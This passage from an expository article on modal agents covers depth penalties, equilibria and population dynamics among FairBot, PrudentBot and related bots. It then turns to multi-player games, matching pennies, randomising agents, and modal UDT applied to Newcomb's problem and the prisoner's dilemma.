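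| ⊥ | D | D | D at every height |
| □⊥ | C | D | C at height 0, then D |
| □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ | D | C | D at every height |
| □Q | C | C | C at every height |

The four agents are DefectBot, N, WaitFairBot₀ and FairBot. All of them are unexploitable if PA is sound, because in reality each one either never cooperates or cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent does. Eight of the sixteen agents cooperate with themselves, including CooperateBot and U, but only FairBot is also unexploitable. The commenter's answer for depth 1 is correct.

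Another reader asked whether a certain variant of FairBot has rank 0. It defects if a proof of under 1,000 symbols shows that it defects while its opponent cooperates, and otherwise follows FairBot's rule. GL can't express the length limit. Without the limit, the formula is

P ↔ □Q ∧ ¬□(¬P ∧ Q).

This agent has rank 0, since an agent's condition may mention its own move, but it turns out to be DefectBot. At height 0 every box is true, so the agent defects. At any greater height, suppose that it has defected at all lower heights. If the opponent cooperated at all of them, □(¬P ∧ Q) is true and the agent defects. If the opponent defected at one of them, □Q is false and the agent also defects. The extra test was meant to catch opponents that can be exploited, but the agent's own earlier defections make □(¬P ∧ Q) true whenever the opponent has cooperated at every lower height.

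### Infinitely many FairBots

The commenter's counterexample at depth 2 is E, the two-box FairBot defined by P ↔ □□Q. It meets both conditions but isn't equivalent to FairBot, because PrudentBot defects against it.

E and FairBot differ less than this suggests. If PA is sound, it proves □Q exactly when it proves Q, so the two agents make the same actual move whenever their opponents' moves have the same row. What differs is how strong a theory one needs to prove that they defect. Here they are against DefectBot, with a three-box version added:

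| Agent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □Q (FairBot) | C | D | D | D |
| □□Q (E) | C | C | D | D |
| □□□Q | C | C | C | D |

An opponent can treat the agents □^kQ differently only if it reasons about them, as PrudentBot does. The version of PrudentBot that runs its second test in PA+n cooperates with □^kQ exactly when 1 ≤ k ≤ n. So no two of these agents are equivalent, and there are infinitely many unexploitable agents of rank 0 that cooperate with themselves.

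A later reply in *Is there only one fairbot* connects PrudentBot's defection with what one can prove about safety. PA+1 can't prove that E defects against DefectBot, so it can't prove that E is unexploitable. That is true, but it doesn't set E apart from FairBot, because PA+1 can't prove that FairBot is unexploitable either. N is enough to show this:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| N against FairBot | C | D | D |
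| FairBot against N | C | C | D |

At height 1, FairBot cooperates while N defects, so PA+1 can't rule out that N exploits FairBot. More generally, for each n ≥ 1, an opponent with the formula □^n⊥ exploits FairBot at height n, so PA+n can't rule that out. Therefore no theory in the tower proves that FairBot is unexploitable against every opponent, although every theory from PA+1 on correctly proves that DefectBot doesn't exploit it.

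The discussion also raised the hope of enumerating inequivalent agents, by depth within each rank. The list of rank-0 agents starts with sixteen and then grows very quickly. At depth 2, a box can distinguish eight kinds of world, since Q is either true or false there and one of the four cases holds. A world can't see every collection of these kinds, because any world that sees others must see one that sees nothing, and the remaining kinds need suitable worlds below them. That leaves 85 possible collections. The designer can choose a move for each, which gives 2⁸⁵ agents, or about 4 × 10²⁵.

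### Charging for depth

Designers have a motive to submit simpler agents if reasoning lowers their payoff. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, studied a prisoner's dilemma with Howard's payoffs in which each player also loses ε times the depth of its agent, where ε is a small positive number. This penalty is zero for CooperateBot and DefectBot, ε for FairBot and 2ε for PrudentBot. The version of PrudentBot that uses PA for both tests would have a penalty of only ε, but it defects against every modal agent.

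Among these four, the best replies are:

| Opponent | Best reply | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | FairBot | 2 − ε |
| FairBot | CooperateBot | 2 |
| CooperateBot | DefectBot | 3 |
| DefectBot | DefectBot | 1 |

PrudentBot and FairBot can't be exploited, so the best reply to either is to cooperate with as little reasoning as possible. CooperateBot does this against FairBot, but PrudentBot would exploit it. There is no reason to cooperate with CooperateBot. The only pair of mutual best replies is DefectBot against DefectBot.

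Garrabrant believes that this is the only such pair among all modal agents, but didn't prove it. He wanted to derive it from another unproved statement: if an agent of depth n cooperates with another agent of depth n, it also cooperates with some agent of depth n−1. That statement is false. Take the agent that cooperates only if PA proves neither that its opponent cooperates nor that it defects:

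H(X) ↔ ¬□X(H) ∧ ¬□¬X(H).

H has depth 1, and so does M, which cooperates with everyone because PA is consistent. The only agents of depth 0 are CooperateBot and DefectBot.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| H against CooperateBot | D | D | D |
| H against DefectBot | D | D | D |
| H against M | D | D | C |

H cooperates with M but with neither agent of depth 0. Garrabrant's conjecture may still be true, since H and M aren't best replies to each other. DefectBot gets 3 against M, and N gets 3 − ε against H. But the conjecture needs a different proof or, as Garrabrant suggested for this case, a different way of applying the penalty.

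### A mixture that keeps cooperation going

Designers can also choose an agent at random. Let c, d, f and p be the probabilities that the opponent submits CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. The expected payoffs are:

| Agent submitted | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2c + 2f |
| DefectBot | 1 + 2c |
| FairBot | 2 − d − ε |
| PrudentBot | 1 + 2c + f + p − 2ε |

Suppose nobody submits DefectBot, so that d = 0 and c + f + p = 1. CooperateBot then gets 2 − 2p, which equals FairBot's 2 − ε if p = ε/2. PrudentBot gets 2 + c − 2ε, which equals FairBot's payoff if c = ε. The remaining probability, 1 − 3ε/2, goes to FairBot.

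All three agents get 2 − ε against this mixture, as much as two FairBots get from each other. DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε, which is less when ε is below 1/3. If ε is 0.1, for example, a player submits FairBot 85% of the time, CooperateBot 10% and PrudentBot 5%, and expects 1.9 points, while DefectBot would get 1.2.

This equilibrium surprised Garrabrant, who had assumed that only DefectBot could survive once reasoning was penalised. CooperateBots reduce their penalty by leaving FairBots to deal with defectors, and FairBots reduce theirs by leaving PrudentBots to deal with CooperateBots. No further agents are needed to punish FairBots, because PrudentBot's gain from exploiting CooperateBots exactly offsets the penalty for its second level of depth.

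The game has two worse equilibria, in which each player gets 1. In one, both submit DefectBot. In the other, both submit DefectBot with probability 1 − ε and FairBot with probability ε, so that FairBot gains just enough from meeting another FairBot to offset the penalty for submitting it.

For ε below 1/4, these three are the only equilibria among the four agents. Garrabrant's proof goes through the cases:

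- A player who is indifferent between CooperateBot and DefectBot must face FairBot exactly half the time. PrudentBot would then do better than both, so nobody mixes the two.
- PrudentBot does worse than FairBot against a player who never submits CooperateBot. If neither player submits it, only DefectBot and FairBot are left, which gives the two bad equilibria.
- If just one player submits CooperateBot, that player can use only CooperateBot and FairBot. The other player then has no use for FairBot, because CooperateBot does better. That leaves DefectBot and PrudentBot, both of which exploit CooperateBot, so submitting CooperateBot earns 0 and FairBot would have been better.
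- If both submit CooperateBot, neither submits DefectBot. Each must also submit FairBot, or DefectBot would beat CooperateBot, and PrudentBot, or CooperateBot would beat FairBot. The equations above then fix the probabilities.

A commenter found a fourth equilibrium when ε is between 1/4 and 1/3. It uses all four agents, with probability ε for CooperateBot, 1 − 3ε for DefectBot, 1/2 for FairBot and 2ε − 1/2 for PrudentBot. Each player gets 1 + 2ε, which is less than in the good equilibrium.

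### Why no other agent does better

Garrabrant also proved that the good mixture is an equilibrium when players may submit any modal agent. An agent can get at most 3 from CooperateBot and at most 2 from FairBot and PrudentBot, so the most it can get from the mixture before penalties is 3ε + 2(1 − ε) = 2 + ε. An agent of depth 2 or more loses at least 2ε in penalties, which leaves it with at most 2 − ε. The only agents of depth 0 are CooperateBot and DefectBot.

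An agent of depth 1 could do better only if it defected against CooperateBot and still achieved mutual cooperation with FairBot. Garrabrant rules this out by reasoning about what PA+1 proves. On the chain, the argument for an agent X of depth 1 is:

1. At height 0 all boxes are true, so FairBot cooperates with everyone there, just as CooperateBot does.
2. X's move at height 1 depends only on moves at height 0, so X makes the same move against both at height 1.
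3. Against CooperateBot, every variable in X's formula becomes ⊤. This leaves a closed formula of depth at most 1, which is constant from height 1 up. So if X defects against CooperateBot, it already does so at height 1.
4. X therefore defects against FairBot at height 1, and FairBot defects from height 2 up.

Theorem 4.10 rules out rank 0 at every depth, and this argument rules out depth 1 at every rank. PrudentBot has rank 1 and depth 2, which are the lowest values possible for an agent with this behaviour.

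### What happens in a population

In Garrabrant's first simulation, a large population consists of the four agents, and each type grows in proportion to its numbers and its average payoff. A population of almost all DefectBots is stable because the few other agents don't meet one another often enough to make up for their losses. The mixture of DefectBots with a fraction ε of FairBots is unstable because FairBots do better the more of them there are.

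The good mixture is unstable too. Without DefectBots, CooperateBot earns ε − 2p more than FairBot, and PrudentBot earns c − ε more. So CooperateBots spread while PrudentBots are rare, PrudentBots spread once there are enough CooperateBots to exploit, and the CooperateBots then decline. Garrabrant saw in a simulation that a small disturbance leads to a slow outward spiral, but didn't prove it. One can prove it by writing down how small deviations in c and p change over time:

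| | Effect of the deviation in c | Effect of the deviation in p |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of c | −ε²/2 | −2ε(1 − ε) |
| Rate of change of p | (ε/2)(1 − ε/2) | ε² |

The diagonal entries add up to ε²/2. Because this sum and the determinant are both positive, deviations from the equilibrium grow. For small ε, they circle the equilibrium as they grow, and with ε = 0.1 they grow by nearly a fifth on each circuit.

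In Garrabrant's simulations with small ε, the spiral leads from almost all starting populations to a large cycle rather than to general defection. The population is nearly all FairBots for most of the cycle. Eventually CooperateBots become common enough to matter, PrudentBots exploit them, and FairBots then replace the PrudentBots. DefectBots remain very rare throughout. As ε shrank, fewer starting populations seemed to end in defection.

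In a second simulation, agents join one at a time, and each permanently becomes whichever of the four types does best against the agents already there. No new agent became a DefectBot unless there were very few FairBots and PrudentBots at the start. Garrabrant expects most other models to show little defection too, but these simulations include only four types of agent out of infinitely many.

PrudentBots can keep a population of FairBots from gradually filling up with CooperateBots and then falling to DefectBots, which another forum commenter had argued would happen. When DefectBots are rare, they outperform FairBots only if CooperateBots make up more than (1 − ε)/2 of the population, which is nearly half. PrudentBots outperform FairBots once the share of CooperateBots passes ε, so as long as some PrudentBots survive, they start to reduce the number of CooperateBots long before DefectBots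 can outperform FairBots.

### Depth and the height at which a match settles

A penalty based on depth is the same for FairBot against every opponent. One reader objected that FairBot's penalty should be smaller against CooperateBot than against another FairBot, and suggested basing it on the length of the proof or the time needed to find it.

Jaime Sevilla, who wrote the Wolfram program for modal agents, also found this measure of depth unnatural. He had expected a simple relation between the depths of two agents and the height at which their match settles. He spent about four days trying to count the boxes in the solutions that one proof of the fixed-point theorem produces. The counts grew too fast for him to use them in the rest of the argument, and he reported no interesting results.

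Depth alone can't give such a bound. Let T₀ be DefectBot, and let each later agent cooperate if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with the agent before it:

Tₖ₊₁(X) ↔ □X(Tₖ).

T₁ is TrollBot. Every agent from T₁ on has depth 1, because each formula adds one box *beside* the earlier ones and not around them. But Tₖ's move against itself is □^(2k)⊥:

| Agent playing itself | Rank | Depth | Defects from height |
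|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| T₂ | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| T₁₀ | 10 | 1 | 20 |

The match can take arbitrarily long to settle, even though the depth stays the same. Rank and depth together do bound how long a match can take, because there are only finitely many inequivalent agents of any given rank and depth, and so only finitely many matches between them. Finding the bound by listing the agents seems impractical, since there are 2⁸⁵ of them at rank 0 and depth 2.

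The number of distinct boxed formulas is a better guide. Tₖ's match with itself involves 2k of them and settles at height 2k, which is the limit the algorithm guarantees. This limit is easy to prove because it concerns only the rows of truth values. Sevilla's Arbital entry on the fixed-point theorem also describes solutions by the heights at which they are true, so there is no need to count the boxes in a particular formula.

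Garrabrant's *Modal SAT Self Cooperation* uses a limit of this kind. Suppose an agent A obtains cooperation from every opponent on one list and defects against every opponent on another. Garrabrant modifies A so that it still does both and also cooperates with itself. He picks a number n larger than the total number of boxes in the listed opponents, and uses two agents that cooperate with everyone, the first from height n up and the second from height n+1 up. The modified agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. It also cooperates with any opponent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second, including copies of itself. Against everyone else it plays like A.

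The listed opponents have too few boxes to treat the two test agents in this way, so the new rules don't affect them. A reader discovered that the first version of the construction was wrong, because the modified agent cooperated at height 0 and could lose a partner that A had. In the corrected version, the new rules apply only at height n+1 or above.

This method makes self-cooperation possible but not safe, because an opponent can treat the two test agents in the required way and then defect against the modified agent, which never checks for this. The method is also slow, because the rule for recognising copies applies only from height n+3. Garrabrant thinks that about log k heights plus a small constant should be enough to tell k agents apart, however many boxes the agents contain, but he gives no full proof.

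## Games with more moves or players, and single-agent decisions

In the prisoner's dilemma, one formula is enough to describe an agent, because a player who doesn't cooperate defects. Barasz and colleagues' definition of a modal agent extends to all games with more moves or players, and so does the calculation on the chain, but some of the favorable results about cooperation don't.

### One formula for each move

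In any game where each player has finitely many moves, a modal agent for one of the positions has two parts. The first is a finite list of statements about the other players, each of the form "player t makes move s when Y plays in my position", where Y is either the agent itself or an agent of lower rank for the same position. The second is a fully modalized formula for each of the agent's moves, with those statements as variables. GL must prove that exactly one of these formulas holds, and the agent makes the move whose formula holds.

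PrudentBot fits this pattern. It considers what its opponent does against DefectBot. Its formula for cooperating is the one given earlier, and its formula for defecting is the negation of that one.

For an example with three moves, suppose that Anna and Ben want to meet and can each go to the café, the park or the station. Anna's agent goes to the café if PA proves that Ben's agent goes there. Failing that, it goes to the park if PA proves that Ben's agent goes there, and otherwise it goes to the station. With c and k for "the other goes to the café" and "the other goes to the park", its formulas are:

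café: □c

park: ¬□c ∧ □k

station: ¬□c ∧ ¬□k

Exactly one of these is true, whatever the values of the boxes. Ben's agent is the same except that it tries the park before the café.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's agent | café | park | station |
| Ben's agent | park | café | station |

At height 0 every search succeeds, so each agent goes to its first choice and they miss each other. At height 1 each goes where the other went at height 0, and they miss each other again. From height 2 on, no search succeeds and they meet at the station. If both had tried the café first, they would have met there.

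The procedure is the same as for the prisoner's dilemma, except that the list of matches is longer. Moves at height n still depend only on moves at lower heights, and each agent has exactly one move at each height because GL proves that exactly one of its formulas holds. If ten players each submit an agent with a single third party, each of the ten places in a match can be filled by the agent or its third party, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches.

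### A game without an equilibrium

Modal agents are attractive partly because they make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. FairBot against PrudentBot is a *strong* Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by switching alone, and the two can't both do better by switching together. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no strong Nash equilibrium, since both players would gain by moving together from defection to cooperation.

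Not every game between modal agents has a strong equilibrium. Suppose three pirates each propose a way to divide ten gold coins. If at least two proposals agree, they divide the coins that way, and otherwise they throw the coins overboard. Whatever agents the pirates submit, one pirate can expect at least a third of the coins shared out. The other two could instead submit agents that always propose the same division of all ten coins between themselves, with more for each than before. Two pirates can therefore always do better by changing their agents together, even though the agents can read each other's code.

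A worse problem arises in matching pennies, which has only two players. Each chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. In the ordinary game, the equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin. When they submit modal agents instead, there is no equilibrium, even if they choose their agents at random.

The proof starts with an agent for player 2 that we can call PerseveranceBot. At each height above 0 it makes the move that would have beaten its opponent one height lower. As we saw, a modal agent's move is eventually constant on the chain whatever its opponent does, so PerseveranceBot eventually beats every modal agent. Here it plays an agent for player 1 that plays heads exactly if PA proves that its opponent plays heads:

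| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's agent | heads | heads | tails | tails |
| PerseveranceBot | heads | tails | tails | heads |

PerseveranceBot isn't a modal agent, since against an opponent that never settled it would never settle either. But we can cut it off at a height N, so that at all greater heights it responds to what its opponent did at height N. This version is modal. At any height above m, the formula

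□(□^(m+1)⊥ ∧ ¬□^m⊥ → the opponent plays heads)

expresses that the opponent plays heads at height m, because m is the only height at which the condition before the arrow is true. The agent needs only finitely many such formulas, plus closed formulas that distinguish its own height.

For any *finite* set of opponents, we can choose N large enough that all of them have settled by N. N must also be large enough for their third parties, because an opponent may consider how our agent plays against those. The cut-off version then makes the same moves as PerseveranceBot and beats every agent in the set.

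Now suppose player 1 chooses an agent at random. There are only countably many modal agents, so some finite set of them contains player 1's choice with a probability of, say, 99.9%. Player 2 can submit an agent that beats every agent in that set. The same argument works for any probability below 100%, and with the roles reversed. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win 100% of the time, which is impossible. The game has no equilibrium, like the game in which whoever names the larger number wins.

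This argument requires infinitely many agents. Duclaux and colleagues let players choose from a finite set of programs, so choosing a program is itself a finite game, and Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, possibly one in which players choose their programs at random.

### Agreeing on who exploits whom

Change the prisoner's dilemma so that a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 instead of 3. The other payoffs stay as they were: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 0 for the exploited player. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium with 2 each, but that is now a poor result. If each player chooses between CooperateBot and DefectBot by tossing a coin, they expect 3.25 each. If each cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is

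2p² + 10p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 8p − 7p²,

which is greatest at p = 4/7, where it is 23/7, or about 3.29.

They could get 5 each if one of them always exploited the other and chance decided which. That seems to require a coin that both can see. Modal agents can manage without one, because each agent can read which agent the other player happened to choose. Player 1 picks X₁ or X₂ with equal probability, and player 2 picks Y₁ or Y₂:

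| Agent | Cooperates with Z exactly if |
|---|---|
| X₁ | □(¬□⊥ → Z defects against X₁) |
| X₂ | ¬□(¬□⊥ → Z cooperates with X₂) |
| Y₁ | □(□⊥ → Z cooperates with Y₁) |
| Y₂ | □(□⊥ → Z defects against Y₂) |

Here is X₁ against Y₁:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| □(¬□⊥ → Y₁ defects) | true | true | false |
| □(□⊥ → X₁ cooperates) | true | true | true |
| X₁ | C | C | D |
| Y₁ | C | C | C |

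Y₁ considers only height 0, where X₁ cooperates, so Y₁ cooperates at every height. X₁ ignores height 0. From height 2 on, X₁'s search fails because Y₁ cooperates at height 1, so X₁ defects. X₁ gets 10 points and Y₁ gets 0.

The other three matches also settle by height 2. With the X agent's move first in each pair, the results are:

| Match | 0 | 1 | 2 and above | Who gets 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
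| X₁ against Y₁ | C, C | C, C | D, C | player 1 |
| X₁ against Y₂ | C, C | C, D | C, D | player 2 |
| X₂ against Y₁ | D, C | D, D | C, D | player 2 |
| X₂ against Y₂ | D, C | D, C | D, C | player 1 |

The move at height 0 affects nobody's payoff directly, so it can serve as a signal. X₁ cooperates at height 0 and X₂ defects. Y₁ cooperates if the signal is C, and Y₂ cooperates if it is D. Both X agents end up doing the opposite of the Y agent. Player 1 gets the 10 points if the two subscripts match, and otherwise player 2 does. If one player chooses a subscript at random, the other can't change the odds by favouring one.

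The trick works in any game. Player 1 draws a plan with one move for each player from whatever joint distribution the players want. Player 1 then submits an agent whose moves at the lowest heights encode the others' parts of the plan, and the other players' agents read their parts from those moves. N heights with two possible moves at each can encode 2^N plans, so the code can be short.

### Making the agreement hold

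The four agents aren't in equilibrium, because either player would score higher by submitting DefectBot instead. As player 2, DefectBot exploits both X₁ and X₂ and gets 10 points every time. As player 1, it exploits only Y₂, but its average of 5.5 is still better than 5.

The remedy replaces each of the four agents with an infinite series of agents, numbered from 0, that starts with the original. The nth agent in Y₂'s series cooperates with an opponent only if the opponent passes Y₂'s original test and all the agents numbered below n in Y₁'s series exploit that opponent. The other three series follow the same pattern. Each player picks one of two series with equal probability, and then picks the nth agent in it with probability 0.9^n/10.

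Agents that follow the agreement pass all the extra tests, so the payoffs are still 5 each. DefectBot doesn't pass them all. As player 1, it averages 1.45, because it exploits agent 0 in Y₂'s series, which it meets one time in twenty, and everyone else defects. As player 2, it gets 1.9.

A cleverer deviation does no better than keeping to the agreement. Suppose that player 1 submits an agent that exploits someone in Y₂'s series, and let n be the number of the last agent it exploits there. To pass the tests, it must let agents 0 to n−1 in Y₁'s series exploit it. It can't exploit anyone in Y₁'s series, because it defects at height 0 and those agents cooperate only with opponents that cooperate at that height. It therefore gets at most 5 − 3.1 × 0.9^n, which is below 5. If it exploits infinitely many agents in Y₂'s series, everyone in Y₁'s series exploits it and it gets at most 5. The other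 cases are similar.

The ranks in each series grow without limit. In any equilibrium that gives player 1 more than 2, player 1's agents cannot have a highest rank. If they did, an agent X of that rank would have to exploit some agent Y that player 2 uses. Player 2 could then earn more by replacing Y with an agent that runs enough tests to tell X apart from the other agents player 1 is likely to submit, defects against X, and otherwise plays like Y, so the original choice would not be an equilibrium.

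### Agents that randomise

In matching pennies the players could randomise, but the agents they submitted couldn't. We can let an agent randomise by having it choose among finitely many probability distributions over its moves, according to what it can prove about the probabilities the other agents use. For example, player 1's agent might play heads if PA proves that its opponent plays heads with probability above 1/2, and otherwise toss a fair coin.

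To keep matches computable, the probabilities must be algebraic numbers (solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients), and the agents' tests must be polynomial inequalities. PA can decide any such inequality between given algebraic numbers, so each agent has a definite distribution at each height, and we can fill in the table as before.

Every game with algebraic payoffs now has an equilibrium. The ordinary game has one by Nash's theorem, and at least one of its equilibria has algebraic probabilities. Each player can submit an agent that plays that player's strategy from such an equilibrium and ignores its opponents. In matching pennies, for example, both agents toss a fair coin.

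Agents can also improve on such an equilibrium if another set of distributions would be better for everyone. Each agent plays its distribution from the better set if PA proves that all the others play theirs, and by Löb's theorem they all do. If an agent deviates, the others return to the old equilibrium and play as if the chain began just above the height of the first deviation. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with mutual defection as the old equilibrium and mutual cooperation as the better outcome, this method produces FairBot. In the version with 10 points for exploitation, it can produce an agent that cooperates with probability 4/7 if PA proves that its opponent does the same, and otherwise defects. Two such agents are in equilibrium and get about 3.29 points each.

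They can't get 5 each this way. That would require one player to exploit the other every time, and if an agent randomises its own move, there is some chance that neither exploits the other. Only deterministic agents can reach an average of 5, and as we saw, those need unlimited rank. It is an open question whether every game between randomising agents has an equilibrium that no other choice of agents would improve for everyone. Even if it does, an arrangement that requires players to draw from agents of ever higher rank is a poor model of how real programs might coordinate.

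### One agent and a universe

The same equations can describe an agent with no opponent, only a situation in which its action leads to some outcome. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* begins with an agent that has a yes-or-no decision, a, and a single goal, o. It decides yes exactly if PA proves that deciding yes implies reaching the goal:

a ↔ □(a → o).

The post tries four universes:

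| The agent reaches the goal | Solution for a | Decision | Goal reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| never | □⊥ | no | no |
| if it decides yes | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| if it decides no | □⊥ | no | yes |

The agent reaches the goal wherever that is possible, although the equation doesn't represent its decision as causing anything. The post compares this to the relation between 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, where neither fact causes the other.

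*From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to get such equations from programs. The agent is a program with access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. To find out whether a sentence has a proof, the agent passes the oracle a program that searches for one and stops when it succeeds. The universe is a second program. In the post's example it runs the agent and returns 10 if the agent takes action a₁, and 5 otherwise. The agent takes a₁ if it can prove that a₁ leads to 10, and otherwise takes a₂. With a for "the agent takes a₁" and u for "the universe returns 10", reading the two programs gives

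u ↔ a

a ↔ □(a → u).

That is the third row of the table, so the agent takes a₁ and gets 10. Only the agent's line needs a box, because the universe can run the agent, while the agent has to rely on proofs.

### Modal UDT

With several actions and outcomes, the rule becomes modal UDT. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which grew out of ideas by Wei Dai, Yudkowsky and others. For some fixed number ℓ, the agent does this:

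```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each action, in a fixed order:
        if PA+ℓ proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome":
            take this action and stop
take the default action
```

Each action's formula is true exactly when the first successful test belongs to that action, or when all tests fail and the action is the default. Exactly one of these formulas is true, as in the general definition of a modal agent.

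If the agent doesn't take an action, the statement that it does implies anything at all, which is an obvious worry. Suppose the agent can take either a $10 note or a $5 note. If it tests the $10 note first, it takes that note at every height. PA therefore proves that it doesn't take the $5 note, and so proves "if I take the $5 note, I get $10". Benja Fallenstein pointed out in a comment that PA can sometimes prove such spurious implications, contrary to what *Using modal fixed points* stated, but that they do no harm when the agent already gets the best outcome. If the agent tests the $5 note first, it takes that note at height 0 and gets $5, so the spurious implication fails there and PA doesn't prove it. From height 1 on, the agent takes the $10 note.

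The choice of ℓ can matter. Suppose the universe pays 10 if the agent takes a₁ and PA is consistent, and 5 otherwise. With a₁ tested first, the actions and payoffs are:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT in PA | a₁, 5 | a₂, 5 | a₁, 10 | a₂, 5 |
| Modal UDT in PA+1 | a₁, 5 | a₁, 10 | a₁, 10 | a₁, 10 |

PA can't prove that a₁ yields 10, because that depends on PA's own consistency. It can prove that a₂ yields 5, so the agent chooses a₂.

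Raising ℓ far enough always gets the agent the best available outcome if the outcome depends only on the agent's actual action and on closed formulas such as ¬□⊥. All those formulas are constant from some height up, so if ℓ is at least that height, each action has a fixed outcome from height ℓ up. Once the agent has taken an action at one of these heights, any test that pairs that action with the wrong outcome fails at every greater height, while a test that pairs an action with its real outcome never fails. The agent can therefore act on each wrong test at most once before it reaches a correct one, and because it tests better outcomes first, it eventually gets the best outcome available.

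### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches for proofs

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take just the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

If the predictor runs the agent's program, the outcome depends only on the action, and modal UDT takes one box from height 2 at the latest. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* reached the same result for an earlier agent that needed an extra rule. That agent first checks whether its theory proves that it won't take some action, and if so, takes that action. A sound theory therefore can't prove that the agent avoids an action, which rules out spurious implications. Modal UDT has no explicit rule of this kind, but a comment on *Using modal fixed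 points* points out that it has one implicitly. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take an action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, which is a reason to take it.

In 2015, two researchers extended the workshop's Haskell program to decision problems. They used it to test modal UDT on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor puts the million in the box if and only if *PA proves* that the agent takes one box. According to the program, modal UDT takes its default action, whatever that is. The researchers had earlier proved a different result on a whiteboard. They rechecked that proof, found a mistake, and then proved the program's answer by hand.

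The answer is right if the agent tests "one box" before "both boxes". With ℓ = 0, the chain looks like this:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes | one | both | both | one | default |
| Million in the box | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 or $1,000 |

The agent doesn't take both boxes at height 0, so "if I take both boxes, I get $1,001,000" is vacuously true there, which is the only reason it takes both boxes at height 1. This costs it the million, because the predictor requires it to take one box at every lower height. By height 4 the agent has taken each action with at least two different results, so every test fails. It then gets $1,000 if it defaults to taking both boxes and nothing if it defaults to taking one.

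If the agent tests "both boxes" first, the default never comes into play:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes | both | both | one |
| Million in the box | yes | no | no |
| Payoff | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

Here the agent takes one box and gets nothing, even if its default is to take both. PA can't prove that taking both boxes pays $1,000, because that would require proving that the opaque box is empty, and hence that a certain sentence has no proof. PA can prove that taking one box pays nothing, and the agent acts on this implication because it finds no other.

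When ℓ ≥ 1, an agent that tests "both boxes" first can prove that the opaque box is empty, so it takes both and gets $1,000. If it tests "one box" first, it takes its default action for every ℓ. It doesn't get the million in any of these cases, although any agent that always takes one box does. The guarantee from the previous section doesn't apply, because the outcome depends on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does.

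### Modal UDT in the prisoner's dilemma

A second player can take the place of the universe, and Fallenstein noted that modal UDT then becomes a modal agent itself. With Howard's payoffs, it tries to prove that some move gets it 3 points, then 2, then 1, then 0. Against an exact copy it cooperates:

| Both copies test first | 0 | 1 | 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperation | C | D | C |
| defection | D | C | C |

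The copies always make the same move, so the agent can't get 3 points, and "if I cooperate, I get 2" is true at every height. The same reasoning works with any program that PA proves equivalent to the agent, so the agent doesn't need to recognise its copy's code.

But if one agent tests cooperation first and the other tests defection first, they are no longer equivalent:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and above |
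|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests cooperation first | C | D | D | C | default |
| Tests defection first | D | D | C | C | default |

By height 4, all of both agents' tests have failed, so they both defect if that is their default. If two programmers wrote the same decision theory but listed the moves in different orders, their agents would lose the cooperation that two separately written FairBots keep. Modal UDT is more general than FairBot because it takes any list of outcomes and any universe, but FairBot is more robust in this game.

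An answer to the LessWrong question *algorithmic formalization of fdt* recommends the Haskell version of modal UDT to someone looking for a precise algorithm for functional decision theory, a family of theories closely related to UDT. It adds that modal UDT as stated requires a hypercomputer, a machine that can do what no ordinary computer can, although there are bounded variants. That is true if the universe can be any program, but an ordinary computer can fill in the table when the universe is also given as a modal formula.

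### Logical inductors

Many decisions don't fit into formulas of GL. An agent may have to act before it can prove what its action leads to, and it would then be useful to know how likely each outcome is. A comment on *Using modal fixed points* suggests that the agent could look for proofs of lower bounds on its expected payoff, but notes that this leaves out everything researchers have learned about uncertainty in mathematics.

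A logical inductor is an algorithm that handles that uncertainty by assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences. It keeps revising the probabilities so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them at bounded risk. It can assign a reasonable probability to a sentence long before anyone proves or refutes it.

A commenter on Arbital's entry about modal combat, evidently someone working on decision theory at MIRI, preferred this approach. They found provability logic more restrictive than logical inductors and had come to doubt that any deeply useful notion of an optimal modal agent exists. They still valued modal combat for illustrating a few basic concepts, but no longer considered it essential to MIRI's research. A reader of the results on matching pennies and the modified dilemma came to a similar conclusion and wondered whether the theory was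 worth developing further.

The failures above support the first half of that view. Modal UDT fails to get the million in one version of Newcomb's problem, and its result there depends on the order of a list. But we know this because the calculation is exact. The guarantees for logical inductors mostly concern the long run, so they don't determine what two particular agents will do on a given day, and there is no short table for checking a proof done by hand.

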